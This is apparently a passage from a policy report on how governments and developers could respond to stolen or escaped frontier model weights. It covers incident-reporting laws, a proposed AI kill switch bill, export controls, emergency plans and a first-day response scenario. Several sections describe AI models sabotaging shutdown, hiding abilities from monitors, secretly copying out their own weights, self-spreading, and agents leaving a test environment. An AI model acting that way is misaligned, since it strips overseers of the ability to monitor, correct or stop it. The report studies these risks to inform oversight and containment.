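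There is much less evidence about biological weapons. Nobody can measure in advance how often a stolen model would turn a failed attempt into a successful one, and the laboratory work may stop most attackers whatever advice they get. But the possible harm is so large, and the defenses so slow, that prevention deserves more weight here than for hacking.

After a theft, this disagreement affects how long responders should keep looking for copies. If the model's main danger is hacking, they may eventually do more good by moving people and money from the search to fixing software. If the model could substantially help someone make a pandemic virus, removing even some of the copies would still matter a great deal, because each copy could give another group the help it needs.

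## Who must report, and who may order what

Police, cloud companies and foreign governments can't help a developer find stolen weights until they know about the theft, but California's and New York's AI laws don't require a report until somebody has been injured. Most government powers to order a shutdown apply to the developer, which no longer controls the stolen copy.

### Reporting duties

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses nearly the same definitions but sets a shorter reporting deadline. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In Europe, the duty to report comes from the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that companies can follow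 to show they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Event involving weights that triggers a report** | Someone gains access to them, changes them or takes them without permission, and this results in death or injury. | The same as in California | The model or an unauthorized person gains access to them or moves them out of secure storage. |
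| **Usual deadline** | 15 days after the developer discovers the incident | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that the incident happened | 5 days after the developer learns that its model was involved |
| **Shorter deadline** | 24 hours, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, on the same condition | 2 days, if the model seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure |
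| **Who receives the usual report** | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |

Suppose an engineer sells the weights of an unreleased model on Monday and the developer finds out on Tuesday. A company that has signed the EU code would have to tell the AI Office by Sunday. California and New York would require a report under their rule on weights only if the theft led to an injury. If someone used the copy to attack a hospital six months later and a patient died, the developer could not know it had something to report until investigators worked out which model the attacker had used.

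Both state laws have another trigger that could apply sooner. A developer must report a model that deceives it to evade its controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer might therefore have to report a model that secretly sent out its own weights, but not an employee who took the same file.

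The injury condition is meant to spare small state offices from handling many minor reports, which is reasonable, but this is a weak argument for applying it to stolen weights. No theft of weights had been publicly confirmed by early December 2026. Even if companies have concealed several, a duty to report every theft would probably produce only a handful of reports a year.

The EU code lists the theft of weights separately from deaths and other harms and gives it its own deadline, so a theft should count as a serious incident even if it has not yet harmed anyone. But a company could argue otherwise, because the code's glossary gives priority to definitions in the AI Act, which defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, such as death or damage to property. The code is also voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025.

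A company that has signed the code must update its report at least every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. Under the code, an incident is resolved once the company has taken steps to repair the harm, "if possible", and to reduce the remaining risk. A company could therefore send its final report while a stolen copy of its model was still running.

None of these reports goes to the public. California and New York exempt them from public-records laws, though officials may pass them to other agencies. New York also requires each large developer to give the state three contact people, which could save a responder hours. Securities rules also require companies with shares listed in the United States to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors.

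Congress had not agreed on a federal framework for AI by July 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act in June, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). Another bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would in its original form stop states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on AI developers. On November 19, one of its sponsors released a summary under which states could instead keep stricter rules, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) reported that no matching bill text had followed.

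### The AI Kill Switch Act

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used an export-control letter to force Anthropic to take two models offline. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, argues that this episode shows why the government needs a proper procedure. Lieu wrote that the government had "no graduated options" and had to improvise with a trade instrument not designed for AI emergencies.

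On July 23, Lieu and Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would require certain companies to keep the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut a model down. The Department of Homeland Security, acting through the director of its cybersecurity agency, CISA, would have to issue the detailed rules within 90 days.

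The bill covers an AI system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. For the bill to apply, the company must also operate the system, offer it to others over a network, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. At October's rental price of $2.74 an hour, $100 million pays for about 36 million hours on one H100. At typical efficiency, that is roughly 5 × 10²⁵ operations, or about half of California's threshold.

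The revenue test could exclude the newest models. Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If "such technology" in the bill means a single model, Anthropic would have been exempt for Fable 5 throughout 2026. A court might interpret the phrase to cover a company's whole line of models, and Homeland Security could revise the definitions each year.

A company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after learning of it. There are four kinds, and none counts if it happens during structured testing:

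- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by gaining unauthorized access to its own weights.

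After determining that such an incident had occurred, Homeland Security could order the company to respond in proportion, but it would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company would then preserve the weights and records, warn users and confirm that it had complied, and officials would check that it had. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If Homeland Security had not answered after five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

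Breaking the rules could bring fines of up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. The larger fine would ruin a company with annual revenue of $500 million, which takes in about $1.4 million a day. But a company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day and could afford to keep a model running for a week while it argued with the government.

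The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) presents the bill as an answer to the June shutdown and the break-in at Hugging Face, but the bill fits neither case well. In June, Amazon researchers had found a way around a model's safeguards, which is not one of the bill's four kinds of incident. In the July break-in, OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test and used an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast pointed out. Homeland Security could argue that the test ended when the agents left their controlled environment, because the bill defines adversarial testing as taking place inside one. Even then, the bill would fit poorly because OpenAI had not yet offered the model to anyone.

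In late November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had elected chair of their caucus on November 18, wanted it passed before the current Congress ended in early January. Otherwise, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Holders the Act would not reach

An emergency order would go only to "the covered entity at issue", and a thief is unlikely to be one. A stolen copy would still be a covered system, because that depends on the cost of developing it. But a criminal group or intelligence agency that runs the copy for its own purposes doesn't offer it to others and hasn't earned $500 million from it. A rival company that sold access might eventually qualify, but if it operated from China, Homeland Security would have no practical way to make it obey or pay.

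Copies that spread by themselves are even further outside the bill, because a program is not a company that can receive an order. The owner of a hijacked server doesn't offer the model to anyone. A cloud company might unknowingly rent machines to the thief, but it would be hard to argue that the company operates the model. Broader definitions could cover more companies, but they would not help against a holder who ignores US law.

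The developer would remain covered, and Homeland Security could order it to shut down its own copy of the model. A shutdown could stop agents that still depended on the developer for inference, but not a copy with its own weights. It would also take the model away from defenders who might be using it to find software flaws.

The bill also doesn't list theft by people as an incident. It does list a model gaining access to its own weights, which is a useful warning sign, but 15 days is too long to wait for that report if the number of copies can double within hours.

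In Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*, TJ Marlin, who runs a company that sells AI security software, made much the same criticism, arguing that the bill "controls providers, not crime" because criminals can use open-weight or foreign models that no US order reaches. He also warned that attackers might try to steal the switch or fake an order. Supporters reply that no law currently guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful systems. That gap matters, and the bill would be a sensible way to close it for hosted models, but it should not count as a plan for a copy that has left its developer's control.

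The EU's power to order recalls has a similar limit, because a recall works only if the company that put the product on the market can get it back or switch it off. The Commission was due to gain this power on August 2, 2026, along with powers to demand information and get access to models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

In May 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel backed an amendment to a British cybersecurity bill that would let the government turn off data centers as well as AI models in a dire emergency. Shutting down a data center could stop a stolen copy of a model running there, even if no one knew who had put it there. It would also cut off every other customer, and officials would need to know which data center the copy was in.

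### Export controls and copies already abroad

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published the first US export control on model weights, as part of a larger rule on AI chips. Companies would have needed a license to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted published weights and made exceptions for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries. On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule and would not enforce it.

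Such a rule has some effect after a theft, because US export law still applies to a controlled item when it moves from one country to another. A foreign company that passed the weights on would need a US license as well, and anyone who knowingly traded in them would risk prosecution or a ban on buying American technology. That could discourage a cloud company in Singapore from storing a copy, but it would not deter an intelligence agency or erase existing copies.

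Since then, the Commerce Department has used narrower tools. It sent Anthropic the June letter, and in November it issued the rule on Chinese-owned companies that rent advanced chips in other countries.

Republicans in Congress are also worried about Chinese models. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The report names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairmen want to keep these models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to support American open-weight models as a replacement.

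They also warn that removing the Chinese models later would take years. If they are right, that is discouraging for anyone who hopes to recall a model after it has spread, because the companies using these models are known, have lawyers and would presumably obey an order to stop, while a thief would have much less reason to cooperate. But part of the difficulty is specific to companies that have built products around a model, since they must find a substitute before they can delete their copies. A recently stolen copy has no such products depending on it.

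On October 16, China's commerce ministry proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models on servers abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

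| Measure | What it restricts | What it could do about a copy already abroad |
|---|---|---|
| **US rule on weights, January 2025 (withdrawn)** | Sending the weights of large closed models abroad | Make it illegal to pass the copy on, and deter companies that do business with the United States |
| **US letter to Anthropic, June 2026 (lifted)** | Foreigners' access to two hosted models | Nothing |
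| **US rule on rented chips, November 2026** | Chinese-owned companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centers | Take rented hardware away from a holder that the rule covers, if officials can identify it |
| **House chairmen's proposals, November 2026** | Use of Chinese models in US government work and sensitive infrastructure | Remove some uses inside the United States |
| **China's draft controls, October 2026** | Deploying restricted Chinese models abroad | Nothing, if the weights are already public |

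The rule on rented chips, which restricts hardware, is the only measure now in force that could interfere with a copy. Even if the rule were applied, a holder could move the copy to three servers of its own. Sanctions could add pressure by cutting a known holder off from American suppliers and banks.

China's controls could also affect stolen American models indirectly. If the final rules discouraged Chinese companies from publishing the weights of their best models, a stolen American model would keep its advantage over published models for longer. The proposal has not stopped such releases, since Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, after the draft came out.

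### Government plans for an emergency

Research on how to respond to a loss of control is recent. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, found gaps at every stage. Governments and companies disagree about which abilities and warning signs matter. They rely mainly on developers to watch their own models, with little independent checking. There is no clear threshold for treating an incident as an emergency. Containment might fail if an AI system gained control of enough resources before anyone noticed.

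Somani and colleagues recommend a shared definition of loss of control, compulsory incident reports, better tracking of computing resources, and regular exercises at AI companies. The definition seems the most urgent of these. OpenAI's on-call staff let a suspicious test continue in June 2026 because nothing they saw clearly counted as an emergency. A government official with less technical knowledge would find that judgement even harder.

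Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, proposed a scale in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix and colleagues, 2025) that grades incidents by severity and duration, from a "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control. Gruetzemacher calls the playbook the most specific plan so far. Its main advice is to limit where people deploy a model, which tools it has and what it may do without approval. Developers and their customers can do this now. After a theft, however, the thief makes all three choices, so the advice helps mainly with models still under their owners' control.

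Gruetzemacher thinks automatic circuit breakers would face little political opposition and could go into use now. Shutting down networks or power deliberately would require authority at the level of national security, and officials would have to decide in advance who has it.

**The United States** has a general plan for cyberattacks that would probably apply. Under a 2016 presidential directive, the FBI leads the investigation of a major cyber incident, Homeland Security helps the victims protect their systems, and the director of national intelligence coordinates intelligence. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the government called for updating its cyber-response guides to cover AI. The 2016 directive does not assign anyone to decide whether an AI is acting without human direction, or when it is safe to end containment.

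**Britain** could use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make temporary emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. The regulations can do roughly what an act of Parliament can, but they lapse after 30 days unless ministers renew them. Ministers could probably use them to close a data center without Sobel's amendment, but a specific power would be faster because they would not have to draft regulations during the crisis. The country's AI Security Institute has staff who could analyze an unfamiliar model, but it is not a regulator and can't give companies orders.

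**China** named AI security among the risks in its revised national emergency plan in February 2025. Since November 2025, it has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, and operators of critical infrastructure to report them within one hour. These deadlines are much shorter than California's, and they might apply to a major theft of model weights. The central government can give direct orders to cloud companies, which should help it act quickly at home. Outsiders know little about how it would handle a model that had spread abroad, or whether it would tell anyone.

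### Contact between governments

Participants in RAND's exercises wanted a private channel for the United States and China to discuss rogue AI. The two countries have made one narrow commitment on controlling AI, a November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans, not AI, should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. It doesn't oblige either side to warn the other about an escaped model.

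Governments could borrow from the convention on nuclear accidents that they adopted in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. It requires a country to notify others promptly of an accident whose radiation could cross its borders. An AI version could require a country to warn others when self-spreading copies of a model are likely to reach them, and to include a fingerprint for recognizing the model.

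The comparison has an important weakness, because other countries can detect radiation but not missing weights. Swedish instruments detected Chernobyl's radiation before the Soviet Union admitted the accident, so concealment had little chance of lasting. A government that warned others about a missing model would also be telling foreign intelligence services that a valuable model was within reach, and some might look for a copy to keep. States therefore have much more reason to warn one another about copies that are already attacking everyone than about a quiet theft.

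Trust is also lower after the June shutdown, which cut off allies along with everyone else. In *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, Bracy quotes Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warning that a country which depends on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight". British researchers and hospitals also lost access, according to the MP Al Carns. In response, allies may insist on running advanced models on their own soil. That would protect them from a US decision to switch a model off, but the weights could then be stolen from more places.

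Police who need practical help on the first day would more likely use the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. Its members include the United States, Japan and most of Europe, but not China or Russia. They keep contact points open around the clock and can ask one another to preserve computer data quickly. Such a request could stop a storage company from deleting the logs that show where a copy of the model went, but it doesn't by itself oblige the company to delete the copy.

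### The first day

Suppose a developer in San Francisco discovers that someone has copied an unreleased model to a rented server in Germany. The developer leads the response at first, because only its staff know what is missing and how dangerous it is. The developer would be wise to call the FBI within the hour, even if no state law required a report. The FBI can contact German police through the Budapest network and ask a US judge for warrants. The German server company could suspend the customer's account under its terms of service, probably before any court acts.

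If the evidence pointed to a foreign intelligence service, the White House would soon take over, since the remaining choices would be diplomatic or military. The FBI would keep investigating, but the intelligence agencies would be better able to locate the copy. The developer would mainly give technical advice.

If the model were spreading by itself, no US agency could manage the response alone. Under the 2016 directive, the FBI would look for anyone who had started the spread, and CISA would help the owners of infected machines. Cloud companies could do the most in the first hours because they control many of the machines that can run a capable model, and they can isolate suspicious machines within minutes, in several countries at once.

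Cloud companies might hesitate to isolate a machine because cutting off the wrong customer could interrupt a hospital or a bank and lead to lawsuits. Governments could reduce that delay by agreeing beforehand what evidence justifies isolation, who may request it at night, and who pays for a false alarm.
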